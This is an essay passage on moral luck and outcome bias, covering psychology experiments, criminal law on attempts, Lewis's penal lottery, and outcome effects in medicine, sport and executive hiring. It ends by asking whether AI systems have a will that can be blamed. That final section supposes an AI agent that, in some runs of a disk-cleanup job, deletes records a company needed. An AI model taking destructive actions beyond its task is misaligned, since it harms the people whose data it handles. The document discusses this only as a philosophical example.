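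A person can show hindsight bias without outcome bias, or the reverse. Suppose two jurors learn that a driver killed a child. The first now thinks the accident was likely all along, and may blame the driver for not foreseeing it. The second estimates the odds just as he would have beforehand, but still blames the driver more than he would have if the child had lived. Only the second juror gives weight to the death itself, as believers in resultant luck think we should.

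Researchers can show each participant one version of a story (a between-subjects design) or both versions (a within-subjects design), and the choice can change the result. Max and Uhl describe an example from Max Bazerman and Ann Tenbrunsel, in which a scientist manipulates data to get a drug approved. People who read that the drug was safe judged the manipulation considerably more moral than people who read that it had lethal side effects. Those who read both versions did not think the side effects should make a moral difference.

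### Belief, desire and consequence

Cushman (2008), in *Crime and punishment*, studied how an agent's desires, beliefs and the consequences of their action affect different kinds of moral judgment. In one of his stories, Jenny is taking a sculpture class and welds a piece of metal that her partner is holding. Cushman varied whether Jenny wants to burn her partner's hand, whether she thinks the heat will travel down the metal and burn it, and whether the partner gets burned or happens to let go. He did the same with seven other stories. Each participant read only one version of each story, so nobody could compare a version in which the partner is burned with one in which the partner lets go.

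In the first three experiments, 1,120 people took part through a website. Each answered one kind of question on a seven-point scale, such as how wrong Jenny's behaviour was or how much blame she deserved. Cushman calculated how much of the variation in average ratings each factor explained.

| Judgment | Belief | Desire | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 62% | 21% | 3% |
| Permissibility | 63% | 21% | 3% |
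| Blame | 50% | 13% | 22% |
| Punishment | 38% | 30% | 20% |

The agent's beliefs mattered most for all four judgments. Whether the harm happened made almost no difference to ratings of wrongness, but it explained about a fifth of the variability in blame and punishment. People assigned a little blame even to agents who neither wanted nor expected to hurt anyone.

"Blame" can simply mean "cause", as when we blame the rain for a cancelled picnic, so some participants may not have been making a moral judgment. Cushman answers that judgments about punishment followed nearly the same pattern, and "punish" doesn't have this causal meaning.

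Cushman thinks two mental processes compete. One traces a harm back to whoever caused it, and the other starts from an action and examines the agent's state of mind. To test this, he changed the stories in which nobody got hurt. In the new versions, Jenny's partner lets go in time but then gets burned by picking up a different piece of hot metal. When Jenny had tried to burn her partner, people blamed her less in this case than when the partner escaped injury.

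In a fourth experiment, 400 people each read one of two stories about a runner who sprinkles poppy seeds on a rival's salad, wrongly believing that the rival has a fatal allergy to them. In one story the rival is unharmed. In the other, the salad already contains hazelnuts, to which he really is allergic, and he dies. Participants chose a prison sentence for the runner, from none to life. When the rival survived, 19.5% chose no prison, compared with 34.5% when the hazelnuts killed him. In a second sample of 200 people, the figures were 16% and 45%. Participants who chose prison gave similar sentences in both cases.

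Cushman calls this "blame blocking". People look for the cause of the death, find that it wasn't the runner, and don't go on to consider what he was trying to do. Neither side of the philosophical debate gives a reason to treat the two runners differently, because they have the same murderous intentions and neither causes any harm.

Guglielmo (2015) notes in *Moral judgment as information processing* that Cushman told participants what the agents believed and wanted. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to infer this, and they may use the harm as a clue.

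### Anna and Beth

Kneer and Machery wrote two stories that resemble Nagel's case of the baby in the bath. Anna leaves her two-year-old son standing next to a full bath while she answers the phone in another room. She believes he will wait for her. Five minutes later, she finds him dead in the water. Beth does the same, but finds her son standing where she left him.

Kneer and Machery recruited Americans through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. In the between-subjects experiment, 196 people read about either Anna or Beth and rated her on seven-point scales. In the within-subjects experiment, 95 other people read both stories and rated both mothers. The table shows the effect of the outcome as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two average ratings divided by the standard deviation of the ratings. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

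| Judgment | *d*, one story each | *d*, both stories | Rated both mothers the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrongness | 0.44 | 0.16 | 89% |
| Blame | 0.39 | 0.24 | 87% |
| Permissibility | 0.26 (not significant) | 0.06 (not significant) | 96% |
| Punishment | 0.79 | 0.47 | 64% |

People who read only Anna's story judged her more harshly than people who read only Beth's story judged Beth. Among those who read both, the remaining difference in ratings of wrongness and blame came from a small minority, but over a third wanted different punishments for the two mothers. In a third experiment, 89 people read both stories and rated how far they agreed that the mothers should be judged alike. Of these, 87% agreed that Anna was just as blameworthy as Beth, but only 52% agreed that she deserved just as much punishment.

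The results were similar for a story about two toymakers who buy paint, without testing it, from a company that has had problems with lead. One toymaker's paint contains lead and kills three children, and the other's is safe. Of 320 people who read about both, 83% blamed them equally and 55% gave them equal punishment. Kneer and Machery then asked the same people about two unnamed agents who do the same thing in the same frame of mind but get different results entirely by chance. Again, 83% agreed that the two were equally blameworthy, and 64% agreed that they deserved equal punishment. When 121 other people answered the abstract questions without reading any stories, about three quarters agreed that the agents were equally blameworthy, and just over half agreed on equal punishment.

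Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophers' puzzle does not arise, because most people who think about both agents blame them equally. Their finding is strong evidence against the claim that people generally blame the unlucky driver more when philosophers describe both drivers to them. However, someone who has just rated Anna may give Beth the same rating to be consistent. Equal ratings also do not show that the participant feels the same about both mothers. Nagel thought that even after people accept an argument against judging agents for things beyond their control, they involuntarily return to judging them that way, and a single rating cannot test this.

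The between-subjects result also matters because, as Kneer and Machery point out, this design resembles ordinary moral and legal judgment, in which people rarely compare what happened with what might have happened.

### Why the unlucky agent seems more negligent

To find out why people judge Anna more harshly, Kneer and Machery gave 566 people one story each. The average wrongness rating was 6.00 for Anna and 5.17 for Beth. Dividing the difference of 0.83 by the standard deviation of about 1.6 gives a *d* of about 0.52. Participants then answered questions about the mother's state of mind and the probability of an accident.

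The two groups gave similar answers about whether the mother knew or believed that an accident was likely. But people who read about Anna agreed more strongly that she *should have* believed it (5.72 against 5.18 for Beth on the seven-point scale). They also put the probability of an accident at 59% on average, compared with 47% for Beth. So people thought Anna was more negligent, but not that she had knowingly taken a bigger risk.

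Kneer and Machery tested the toymaker story on 254 people, who each read one version. They used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through some intermediate factor. Once they accounted for participants' ratings of negligence and probability, the outcome had no significant effect on judgments of wrongness or blame, but it still had a direct effect on punishment.

Skoczeń (2023), in *Renouncing the attempt versus perpetration distinction*, reports that she and Kneer concluded in another paper that when people learn something bad happened, they think it must have been more likely, so they hold the agent more responsible. When people see both the lucky and the unlucky case, the difference in how they judge the two agents disappears.

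Other studies agree about negligence but also find that punishment works differently. Nobes and Panagiotaki asked people about an agent who accidentally harms, or does not harm, a suspected intruder. A worse outcome increased blame and wrongness judgments mainly because it made people think the agent was more negligent. People usually chose severe punishment only if the agent was negligent and the outcome was bad. *They should have known better* reports the same pattern for punishment among 341 people who judged a driver. This pattern fits Nagel's rough formula, in which blame is fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome, better than the view that each contributes separately. But Nagel's formula was about blame, and these participants followed it more closely when they chose punishments.

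Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, use "backwards inference" for inferring an agent's state of mind from a result. On the epistemic argument, this inference can be reasonable. Kneer and Machery distinguish the probability of an accident at the time of the action from its probability in light of what happened. The death of Anna's son may be evidence that he was more likely than Beth's son to climb into the bath. But negligence, in criminal law and in most ethical theories, depends on the probability at the time of the action. Anna was more negligent than Beth only if she had more reason at that time to expect an accident.

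People may also decide that Anna was negligent because they already blame her. Guglielmo reviews theories in which an initial moral reaction influences how people see an agent's causal role and state of mind. Kneer and Machery asked about probability after asking about wrongness or punishment, so some participants may have given a high probability to justify a harsh rating. Mediation analysis cannot rule this out, because the same correlations would appear if the ratings influenced the probability judgments.

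### A poisoner who changes her mind

In 1979, a man named Smith stabbed his uncle twice in the chest, then wept with remorse and drove him to a hospital in Indiana. The uncle survived. Skoczeń uses this case to introduce the renunciation defence, which can reduce or remove the punishment of someone who abandons a crime and prevents the harm. In most of the legal systems she surveys, Smith could not have used this defence if his uncle had died on the way, even though his remorse and efforts would have been the same.

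Skoczeń had 217 people read a story about Anna, a botanist who injects acid into the soil around her neighbour's tree because it blocks her view. A few days later, she has second thoughts and injects an antidote. Each person read one of two endings, in which the antidote either saves the tree or fails. Those who read that the tree died blamed Anna more (*d* = 0.62) and assigned her more punishment (*d* = 0.79), but they did not rate her actions as significantly more wrong.

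When 73 other people read both endings, with a different name for the unlucky botanist, the effect on blame fell to 0.20 and was no longer significant. The effect on punishment fell to 0.31 but remained significant. Most participants rated the two women the same, 83% for blame and 64% for punishment. Skoczeń also asked 103 people directly whether the two deserved equal punishment, and 82% agreed, compared with 52% who agreed about the mothers in Kneer and Machery's study. Skoczeń suggests that people may care less about the outcome when the victim is a tree.

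Skoczeń argues that the law's treatment of renunciation does not reflect what people think is fair on reflection. Her results support treating the lucky and the unlucky botanist more alike, but they do not show that people want to give both credit for the antidote, since ignoring it in both cases would also treat them alike. To find out whether people thought the antidote mattered, she would have needed a third botanist who never changed her mind.

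### Investors who lose money

Max and Uhl suspected that people sometimes think outcomes *should* count. In their first study, 367 Americans read about a financial director who buys complex products whose price depends on the oil price. She works for a bank, a car company or a local authority, and years later her employer makes either a large profit or a heavy loss. Participants rated her behaviour from 0 (very moral) to 100 (very immoral). The average rating was 31.1 after a profit and 37.3 after a loss, a difference of about a quarter of a standard deviation. After a profit, 45% called her decision "investing" instead of "speculating" or "gambling", compared with 33% after a loss.

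In the second study, 368 other people rated the decision before they knew the result. Max and Uhl then told them about the profit or loss and asked them to reconsider. The average rating rose by 0.6 points after a profit and 5.4 points after a loss. Max and Uhl conclude that the outcome bias here is conscious, because people deliberately changed their answers.

The starting scores make this less convincing. Before reading about the result, the loss group had by chance given a lower average rating (32.5) than the profit group (36.6). Adding the average changes gives 37.9 and 37.2, so the two groups ended up judging the director about equally. Some people in the loss group may have been correcting an unusually generous first answer. The instruction to reconsider in light of the result may also have led them to think the result was relevant.

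Even those who changed their answers because of the loss may not have let luck affect their judgment. Someone who knows little about oil-linked products might take a heavy loss as evidence that buying them was reckless. No participant compared a lucky director with an unlucky one, so the study does not show that people would knowingly treat two identical decisions differently.

### Harm as a sign of a bad will

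Critics of the epistemic argument say that people still blame the unlucky driver more even when they know all the facts. In *Dissolving the Puzzle of Resultant Moral Luck*, Levy (2015) answers that we evolved a tendency to treat harm as a sign of a bad will, and that this tendency persists even when we have better evidence.

Levy starts from the common view that blame and punishment evolved to protect cooperation. Early human groups put a lot of time and food into each member, so driving someone away was a serious loss. It made sense only if that person was likely to cheat again, and people who cheat on purpose are more likely to harm the group again than people who cause harm by accident. But cheats have a reason to pass off what they did as an accident. Since harm and bad intentions often go together, Levy thinks we evolved to treat harm itself as a sign of bad intentions.

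According to Levy, we implicitly accept three claims about the two drivers:

1. People deserve blame in proportion to the quality of their will.
2. An action that causes harm comes from a will as bad as the harm.
3. The driver who hit the child has no worse a will than the other driver.

The first two claims imply that the driver who hit the child deserves more blame, and the first and third imply that she does not. We feel torn because we accept all three. The second comes from a specialized mental process that is unaffected by our other beliefs, much as a stick in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight. Levy thinks this also explains why people can blame themselves for bad results even when they know what their intentions were, the case where the epistemic argument was weakest.

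The hindsight explanation is that a bad result makes the accident seem more likely, while Levy thinks it makes the agent's will seem worse. Levy cites a study by Heather Lench and colleagues in which beliefs about the agent's intentions explained some of the extra blame. Kneer and Machery later found that the outcome affected estimates of probability but not judgements about what the agent knew or believed, which favours the hindsight explanation for the stories they used. Levy could reply that people don't report thinking worse of the agent's will in a questionnaire because they aren't conscious of it, but this makes his theory harder to test.

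Levy admits that Cushman's results are a problem for him. If a bad result makes the agent's will seem worse, and judgments of wrongness depend on the will, a bad result should also make the action seem more wrong, but in Cushman's stories it hardly did. Levy suggests that the output of the process behind blame does not feed into the process behind judgments of wrongness. He accepts that his account is speculative.

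### Is the extra blame a mistake?

Levy concludes that we should ignore our reaction to the harm whenever we have better evidence of the agent's state of mind. Both drivers then deserve the blame that fits the harm their conduct was likely to cause. The lucky driver deserves more blame than we are inclined to give her if a death was very likely, and the driver who killed the child deserves less if it was very unlikely.

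This follows only if blame ought to depend on the will alone. The evolutionary story would explain our reaction to harm even if the reaction were correct. Calling the outcome effect a "bias" likewise assumes that results should not count. Experimenters can show that someone misjudged the probability of an accident, but they need a moral premise to show that someone who judged it correctly gave too much weight to a death.

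Kneer and Machery asked how blameworthy Anna was *for leaving her son alone*, which Beth did too. Philosophers who accept luck in scope but not in degree would therefore expect most people to rate the two mothers the same. The answers don't show whether participants also blamed Anna for the death. But the question about punishment had the same wording, so the wording alone cannot explain why so many people wanted to punish Anna more.

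Most of these studies recruited Americans online, and there is little cross-cultural evidence. Max and Uhl mention research by Kristina Olson and colleagues, who found that children as young as three in several cultures prefer lucky people to unlucky ones. But a child can prefer a lucky person without thinking that the unlucky one did anything wrong.

It is also unclear how far the results apply to real harm. The participants did not know Anna or her son, and their ratings had no effect on her. A dice game that Cushman and colleagues ran in 2009 comes closer to real behaviour. According to Guglielmo, people punished a player more both when the roll turned out badly by chance and when the player had meant to cause a bad result. A bad roll is still much less upsetting than a child's death. Grief and anger might make people care more about the outcome than they do in a questionnaire, but someone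 deciding on a real punishment might also think harder about what the agent could have known.

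## What courts, employers and sports teams do about luck

Courts in many jurisdictions punish attempted murder less severely than murder, even when the victim survived only by chance. In experiments, outcomes affected the punishments participants chose more than the blame they assigned. Someone who thinks the two offenders are equally to blame can still accept different sentences if courts have a reason other than desert for the difference. Employers and coaches may also have practical reasons for judging people by results.

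### Attempted crimes and completed ones

Common law courts did not recognize a general offence of attempt until 1784. Before then, "a miss was as good as a mile", according to a remark quoted in *§ 27.02 General Principles*, part of a textbook chapter on criminal attempts. At first, an attempt was only a misdemeanour, a lesser crime, however serious the intended crime.

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a pattern for state legislatures, gives results much less weight. Under section 5.05, an attempt has the same grade as the crime attempted, except that an attempt at a capital crime or a first-degree felony is a second-degree felony.

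Under Connecticut's *Classification of attempt and conspiracy* (2013), an attempt at a class B felony is also a class B felony, but so is an attempt at a class A felony, the gravest kind. Hawaii's *Grading of criminal attempt* (1972) gives every attempt the grade of the crime attempted. According to the original commentary, however, murder had a special sentence, while attempted murder counted as an ordinary class A felony.

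A later part of the textbook chapter, *§ 27.09 Model Penal Code*, attributes the Code's approach to its drafters' aim of correcting people who have shown they are inclined to commit dangerous crimes. Someone who shoots and misses has shown this as clearly as someone who hits. This aim explains why the Code grades most attempts like completed crimes, but not why it makes an exception for the gravest felonies.

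The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart asked in 1968 why a criminal who may be "equally dangerous and equally wicked" should be punished less because the harm he intended happened not to occur. If we punish people to protect others, the criminal who failed is as much of a threat as one who succeeded, and if we punish people because they deserve it, he seems to deserve it as much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which quotes Hart, traces the dispute back to Plato's *Laws*. The Control Principle does not settle what courts should do without the further premise that just punishment depends on how much the offender is to blame, and theorists have questioned both the principle and this premise.

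American civil law also treats careless people differently according to results, and the reason is easier to see. A careless driver who injures someone has to pay damages, but an equally careless driver who injures nobody does not, because there is no victim to compensate. One can support this arrangement and still think, as Khoury does, that the two drivers are equally to blame. Prison sentences compensate nobody, so basing them on results needs a different justification.

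### Why punish a miss less?

The American philosopher David Lewis, in *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance* (1989), looks for a reason to punish successful attempts more heavily than failed ones. He imagines two men, Dee and Dum, who each shoot at an enemy with the same malice and effort. Dee kills his enemy, and the state executes him. Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. They were equally wicked, put their victims at equal risk and are equally likely to kill in future. A heavier penalty for success cannot deter success in particular, because people who attempt murder don't separately choose whether to succeed.

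Lewis considers several defences of the practice. Perhaps the victim's relatives will be satisfied only if the killer suffers, or the public would take a reform to mean that murder matters less than before. Lewis says these may be good reasons to leave the law alone, but they do not show that it is just.

A heavier penalty for success might also seem necessary, since a criminal who has missed would otherwise have nothing to lose by shooting again. Lewis answers that courts could deter the second shot by punishing two attempts more than one, whether or not either succeeds. On another theory, punishment only has to cancel the criminal's gains, and a failed attempt brings none. Lewis thinks a system based on this theory would probably deter only the most calculating criminals. It would also neglect the other purposes of punishment, which are to express society's abhorrence of the crime and to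 protect people from the criminal.

Lewis is also not satisfied by the suggestion that Dee deserves more punishment because of moral luck. To some extent, this only names the puzzle of how Dee can deserve more just because his bullet hit. Lewis finds moral luck easier to understand when two people would both give in to temptation but only one is tempted, because they then act differently. But hitting or missing makes no difference to what Dee and Dum are like or how they acted.

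Lewis partly accepts the argument that success is evidence of a wholehearted attempt. Wholehearted attempts put victims at greater risk, and he agrees that it is just to punish them more. Suppose that 100 people attempt murder. Half plan carefully and have an 80% chance of killing, while the rest make a halfhearted attempt and have a 40% chance. The first group kills 40 people and the second kills 20. A court that treated every killing as proof of a wholehearted attempt would be wrong about 20 of the 60 killers. If it treated every failure as halfhearted, it would be wrong about 10 of the 40 people who failed.

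Lewis objects that success is too rough a measure of how hard someone tried, especially since courts can have other evidence. If older criminals tended to make more wholehearted attempts, and age were a better guide to this than success, sentencing people by age would be less crude than the present practice, but still unjust.

### A lottery in disguise

Lewis then proposes a reason of his own, although he doubts that it is good enough. In essence, an attempted murderer knowingly and wrongfully exposes the victim to a serious risk of death. A court could punish the criminal with a similar risk, which Lewis calls a penal lottery. Armies have used such lotteries to punish mutinous regiments by decimation, in which each soldier faced a one-in-ten risk of execution. Lewis begins with an open lottery and changes it one step at a time.

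1. The convicted criminal draws a straw on the steps of the gallows. If he exposed his victim to an 80% risk of death, he draws from eight short straws and two long ones. If the risk was 40%, he draws from four short straws and six long ones. A short straw means death and a long one means freedom.
2. An official called the Public Drawer draws the straws before the trial, once for each level of risk that the court might find. He keeps the results secret until the court has convicted and sentenced the defendant.
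3. The Drawer announces the results at once, so everyone may know during the trial that this defendant will not die even if the court convicts him.
4. Winners now serve a short prison sentence instead of going free. This makes people take the trial seriously even when they know that the defendant has won.
5. The Drawer replaces the straws with exact re-enactments of the crime, one for each account of what the defendant might have done. The court decides which account is true, and the criminal loses if the stand-in victim in that re-enactment died. Nobody has to calculate the risk, because a carefully aimed shot is more likely to kill the stand-in, just as it was more likely to kill the victim.
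6. The original crime serves as its own re-enactment. If the victim died, the criminal dies. If the victim lived, the criminal serves the short sentence.

The sixth arrangement is how the law already treats Dee and Dum. Lewis claims that none of the steps makes a significant difference to justice, so the present practice is just if and only if the lottery with straws is.

The argument also works with other penalties. Suppose murder carries 30 years in prison and attempted murder carries 5. Someone who exposes a victim to an 80% risk of death then faces an expected sentence of 0.8 × 30 + 0.2 × 5 = 25 years, and someone who creates a 40% risk faces 0.4 × 30 + 0.6 × 5 = 15 years. If Dee and Dum each created an 80% risk, they both faced an expected 25 years when they fired, and luck determined whether each served 30 or 5.

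On this account, the victim's death is both the harm the criminal did and the criminal's losing draw in the lottery, and Lewis thinks people confuse the two. Because Dee suffers a worse fate, they conclude that he is guiltier. If the victim's risk of death was exactly 50%, the lottery could run in reverse, so that the criminal died if the victim lived. The criminal's odds would be the same, and nobody would think him guiltier because his victim had survived.

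Lewis is less sure that a lottery is just. Everyone who faces the same odds gets the same treatment in one sense, but some of them die and others do not. In his dialogue between "Yes" and "No", "Yes" defends the lottery by pointing out that courts do not usually try to make equally guilty people suffer equally. A cheerful man does not get a longer sentence than a morose one to compensate. People also accept lotteries as a fair way to hand out burdens that nobody can divide. "No" objects that the state would be going out of its way to add to the inequalities that fortune produces. "Yes" can reply that the criminals volunteered, since they knew the penalty when they committed the crime. Otsuka makes a similar argument about risks that people could have declined. Lewis thinks that "Yes" is winning the argument, but he concludes that the practice is most likely unjust and admits that he does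 not understand why.

If Lewis is right about the lottery, the law's treatment of murderers is poor evidence for moral luck in results. Dee and Dum can be equally to blame, as Talbert and Zimmerman would say, and still receive different sentences without the law contradicting itself. On Lewis's account, the Model Penal Code is also odd, because it abolishes the lottery for most crimes but keeps it for the gravest ones, where the penalties at stake are heaviest.

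However, few people who want murderers to get longer sentences than those who attempt murder and fail have a lottery in mind. Lewis offers a way to justify the practice, not a history of it, and the people who maintain it may simply believe that killers deserve more punishment.

### Doctors who judge other doctors

It is hard to check whether a court has given an offender the sentence they deserve. Doctors who review a colleague's work answer the narrower question of whether the care was reasonable. Researchers can test whether the patient's outcome affects the doctors' answer by changing the outcome while keeping the rest of the case the same.

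*Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care* (Caplan, Posner and Cheney, 1991) used 21 cases in which patients had been injured under anaesthesia, some temporarily and others permanently. For each case, the researchers wrote a second version that differed only in having a plausible injury of the opposite severity. They randomly divided the versions into two sets and gave them to 112 practising anaesthesiologists, who did not know the purpose of the study. The anaesthesiologists rated the care as appropriate, less than appropriate or impossible to judge.

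Changing the injury from temporary to permanent lowered the proportion of ratings of "appropriate" care by 31 percentage points, and changing it from permanent to temporary raised the proportion by 28 points. In 15 of the 21 pairs, reviewers were significantly less likely to rate the care appropriate when the injury was worse.

The doctors' skill cannot explain the difference, because both versions described the same care. One of the two injuries in every pair was invented, so it could not be evidence of a mistake missing from the description, though a reviewer might have taken a permanent injury that way, much as the epistemic argument suggests. The reviewers' ratings had no effect on anyone's career, but hospitals rely on the same sort of judgment when they review care. If they mostly examine cases that ended badly, they will find fault with some reasonable decisions and overlook similar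 or worse ones that did no lasting harm.

### Narrow wins and narrow losses

*Sticking with What (Barely) Worked*, by the economists Lars Lefgren, Brennan Platt and Joseph Price, examines whether professional basketball coaches changed their starting line-up after very close games. Because a game can't be replayed with a different ending, the study compares narrow wins with narrow losses. It covers more than 20,000 NBA games, and Price describes the results in *The Blame Game*, in Behavioral Scientist. Teams that won by one point and teams that lost by one point had almost the same winning percentage over the five games before and the five games after, so a one-point loss is very weak evidence of how good a team is.

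Even so, coaches were 17% more likely to change the line-up after a close loss than after a close win. A university press release, BYU News' *"Moral victories" might spare you from losing again*, reports line-up changes after a third of narrow losses and a quarter of narrow wins, which would make a change about 33% more likely. The two accounts may define a close game differently. According to the release, the hasty changes led to about one extra loss per team each season.

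The researchers also looked at free throws, the unopposed shots that a team takes after certain fouls. A coach can influence how many the other team gets but has almost no control over how many go in. Teams take about 25 per game and make 75% of them, but even betting markets cannot predict on which nights they will shoot better or worse. On 24 February 2010, the Detroit Pistons made only 10 of their 22 free throws, while the Los Angeles Clippers made 22 of 24. Compared with average shooting by both teams, this luck left the Pistons about ten points worse off, and they lost by six.

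If a team's opponents make 80% of their free throws instead of 70%, they score about 2.5 more points, and the unlucky team's coach is about half a percentage point more likely to change the starters for the next game. This effect is small, but the opponents' free throws give the coach no reason to change the starters.

An earlier version of the paper, by Lefgren, Platt and Price (2011), found the same habit in American football, where coaches revised their attacking strategy even when the defence was at fault. Meier, Flepp and Franck (2023), in *Replication*, confirmed the finding for the NBA and extended it to the top women's professional league, college basketball and the NFL, the main American football league, though the bias had weakened over time in some of these settings.

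Coaches might have a reason to react to a narrow loss even if they know it was bad luck. Owners often fire coaches for losing, and the Phoenix Suns fired Earl Watson after only three games of a season. A coach who changes the line-up may be showing the owners that he is addressing the problem. In that case, the owners may be the ones misled by the result. But the opponents' free throws are such an obscure form of bad luck that the owners would hardly expect him to respond to them in particular, except through their effect on the score.

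Enoch argued that we should judge a coach's choice of shooter by the odds, not by whether the ball went in. Real coaches seem to find this hard, even though nobody has died and getting it wrong loses them games. The same habit of judging by results may explain some of the extra blame people give an unlucky driver. It need not explain all of it, because changing a line-up is mainly a prediction about which players will do best, and later games can show that the prediction was poor. Blaming a driver for a death need not involve any prediction. A defender of moral luck can therefore agree that coaches are wrong to go by narrow results and still deny that people are wrong to blame the driver.

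### Shots that hit the post

In football, a shot that hits the post may bounce into the net or back onto the pitch. Gauriot and Page (2019), in *Fooled by Performance Randomness*, used such shots to study how much credit players get for luck. According to their article in The Conversation, they collected shots that hit the post or crossbar, of which 2,387 (about 18%) went in and 10,679 did not. They matched each goal with misses taken from within 45 centimetres of the same spot, and found no visible difference in skill or performance between the players.

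Sports journalists gave much higher match ratings to players whose shots went in, and coaches gave those players more playing time in the next match. The players did not play better afterwards, and there was no reason to expect them to.

A journalist could defend the higher rating by saying that a goal helps the team and a rebound usually does not, so the scorer did more for his team without playing any better. Philosophers who accept luck in scope but not in degree take a similar view of the driver who hit a child. This defence does not work for the coach, who is choosing players for the next match, where past goals do not count.

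Employers often have to rely on results because they cannot see how hard or how well someone has worked. Gauriot and Page cite the economist Bengt Holmström's informativeness principle, under which employers should reward an imperfect sign of good performance to the extent that it indicates good performance. A salesman's yearly figures reflect luck as well as effort, but it makes sense to base part of his pay on them if harder work tends to raise them. The principle gives no reason to reward a goal over a near miss when the two shots were equally good.

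Some rewards for luck affect a whole career. Gauriot and Page mention a study of young researchers in the Netherlands who applied for postdoctoral grants. Applicants who narrowly qualified were 50% more likely to become professors than those who narrowly missed out, although they did not publish more in the years after the award. They also won much more funding later, perhaps partly because reviewers took the first grant as a sign of ability.

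### Executives and the price of oil

When the price of oil rises, an oil company usually becomes more valuable whoever runs it. Economists can therefore use changes that no executive controls, such as oil prices and the business cycle, to separate a chief executive's luck from skill. Earlier studies found that such luck raises executives' pay at their own companies. *Hiring Lucky CEOs* (Amore and Schwenen, 2022) found that it also makes them more likely to be hired to run another company. Those who moved earned more in their new job, both in absolute terms and compared with others in their new industry, mostly through incentive pay.

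In an earlier version of the study, *The Value of Luck in the Labor Market for CEOs*, hiring a lucky executive made a company perform worse, mostly because its operating costs rose.

Flepp (2021), in *Uninformative Performance Signals and Forced CEO Turnover*, found outcome bias in boards' decisions to force out chief executives, and suggested that this bias may be more common in organizations than previously thought. Flepp and Meier, in *Struck by Luck*, point out that a board cannot observe an executive's ability directly and has to rely on signs that combine ability with luck.

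An employer can also have a reason to pay for luck that it recognizes as luck. If other companies are likely to offer a lucky executive a better-paid job, her own company may have to raise her pay to keep her, even if it doesn't believe she deserves the money. An executive who loses her job because the price of oil has fallen has a stronger complaint, since the board is wrongly treating the fall as evidence about her.

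## Whether an AI system has a will to assess

Philosophers on both sides of the dispute over moral luck assume that agents have something to judge besides results, such as their will, their character or their regard for other people. A board that fires an executive because the price of oil has fallen, for example, could have judged her decisions instead. It is less clear that an AI system has anything of this kind. If a system deletes a hospital's records, we can call the loss terrible, as we would if a fire had destroyed them. But we can ask whether the system was careless or merely unlucky only if something in it functions as a will.

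### Outputs, propensities and aims

Most of the systems in this debate are large language models, which produce text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and a sampling procedure usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same request can get different answers. Developers can also let a model run commands on a computer, and people usually call such a system an AI agent.

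Suppose a company gives an AI agent the same job, clearing space on a disk, a hundred times, and in three runs it deletes records the company needed. The runs began identically and diverged only because the sampling procedure picked different tokens. We could judge each run separately and hold the deletion against those three. Our judgments would then depend on a kind of luck, though not quite luck in results, because the random draw comes before the act. The closest human parallel is Feinberg's coughing fit, which interferes with a decision.

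We could also judge the system's propensity, the rate at which it acts in a given way in a given kind of situation, which here is 3%. All hundred runs then deserve the same verdict, including the 97 that did no harm. Zimmerman similarly tied Georg's responsibility to the probability that he would have shot, though a company can estimate its system's propensity by rerunning the program, and nobody can repeat Georg's meeting with Henrik. Hanna objected that a man who decides not to shoot is plainly not 99% as responsible as a murderer. Whether this objection applies to the 97 harmless runs depends on whether the system *decided* to spare the records.

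*The AI Responsibility Dilemma* summarizes an argument by Danks and Kirby, who draw on the medieval philosopher Thomas Aquinas. He distinguished the intellect, which supplies possible actions, from the will, which chooses among them. On their account, developers supply a system's intellect by programming its capabilities and limits, and the system exercises a form of will when it selects an action within those limits, especially in an unforeseen situation. But a chess program also selects among moves, and nobody resents it for taking a queen, so a will that people could blame must involve more than selection.

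### Sampling and choosing

Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that language models lack whatever more it takes. His argument has five steps:

1. Only an agent that commits itself to what it does can be morally responsible.
2. To commit itself, an agent needs states that are about something for the agent itself, and it must be able to regard its actions as its own.
3. An agent like this has the free will that responsibility requires.
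4. Language models have no such states and cannot regard their outputs as their own, so they lack this free will.
5. Language models are therefore not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

Philosophers call the property of being about something intentionality. Someone who thinks "there is a dog in the yard" has a thought about a dog, and if there is no dog, she is mistaken. A thermometer that shows 22°C also seems to be about something, but only because people read it that way. If the reading is wrong, we would say the thermometer has malfunctioned, not that it made a mistake about the weather. Keshet calls the first kind of intentionality intrinsic and the second derived, and he thinks language models have only the second.

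He supports this with facts about how the models work. Developers train a model to predict the next token in human writing, which rewards it for capturing the statistics of language and not for understanding anything. Random sampling adds variety, but unpredictability does not make an act the agent's own. Some newer models write out intermediate steps and compare several answers. Keshet replies that they typically choose by likelihood or consistency, or by a score that somebody else defined, without recognizing any answer as better supported by reasons.

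Keshet's claim that sampling plays no role in training is out of date. Developers also train current models by reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error method that Tomasik compared to praise and criticism. The model samples many answers, and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. So the statistics of human writing do not fully explain what a model does, because developers have also trained it to get certain results. This does not show that those results matter to the model, but it gives people a better reason to describe it as having aims.

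Keshet answers four objections, including one from Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" and one from functionalism. On Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as though it had them is a good way to predict it. Keshet replies that this describes how people predict a system, not what the system is. Functionalists hold that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role, so a program could have one. Keshet replies that a program could match a person's inputs and outputs without its states meaning anything to it. A functionalist would answer that the causal role includes what happens inside the system, and that there is no further fact about meaning beyond that role. Neither side gives the other much reason to change its view.

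The third objection comes from compatibilists, who could count a model as acting freely if it responded to reasons. Keshet accepts this for the sake of argument but denies that language models respond to reasons. His case depends on what responding to reasons involves. If it means acting differently when the reasons change, researchers can test for it, and models often pass. If it means recognizing reasons *as* reasons, the question is again whether anything means anything to the model.

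Finally, models can write sophisticated moral arguments, but Keshet argues that a model may assert in one conversation that people ought to keep promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two. People also contradict themselves about promises, so the difference would have to be that a person can notice the contradiction and give up one of the claims. Keshet offers no evidence that models can't do the same when shown both claims.

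His view explains why people may find it odd to resent a language model, whatever participants in experiments say about machines. It also permanently groups such models with the people Strawson says we stop resenting and instead see as things to manage, treat or train. On this view, moral luck does not apply to language models, because blaming them is never correct.

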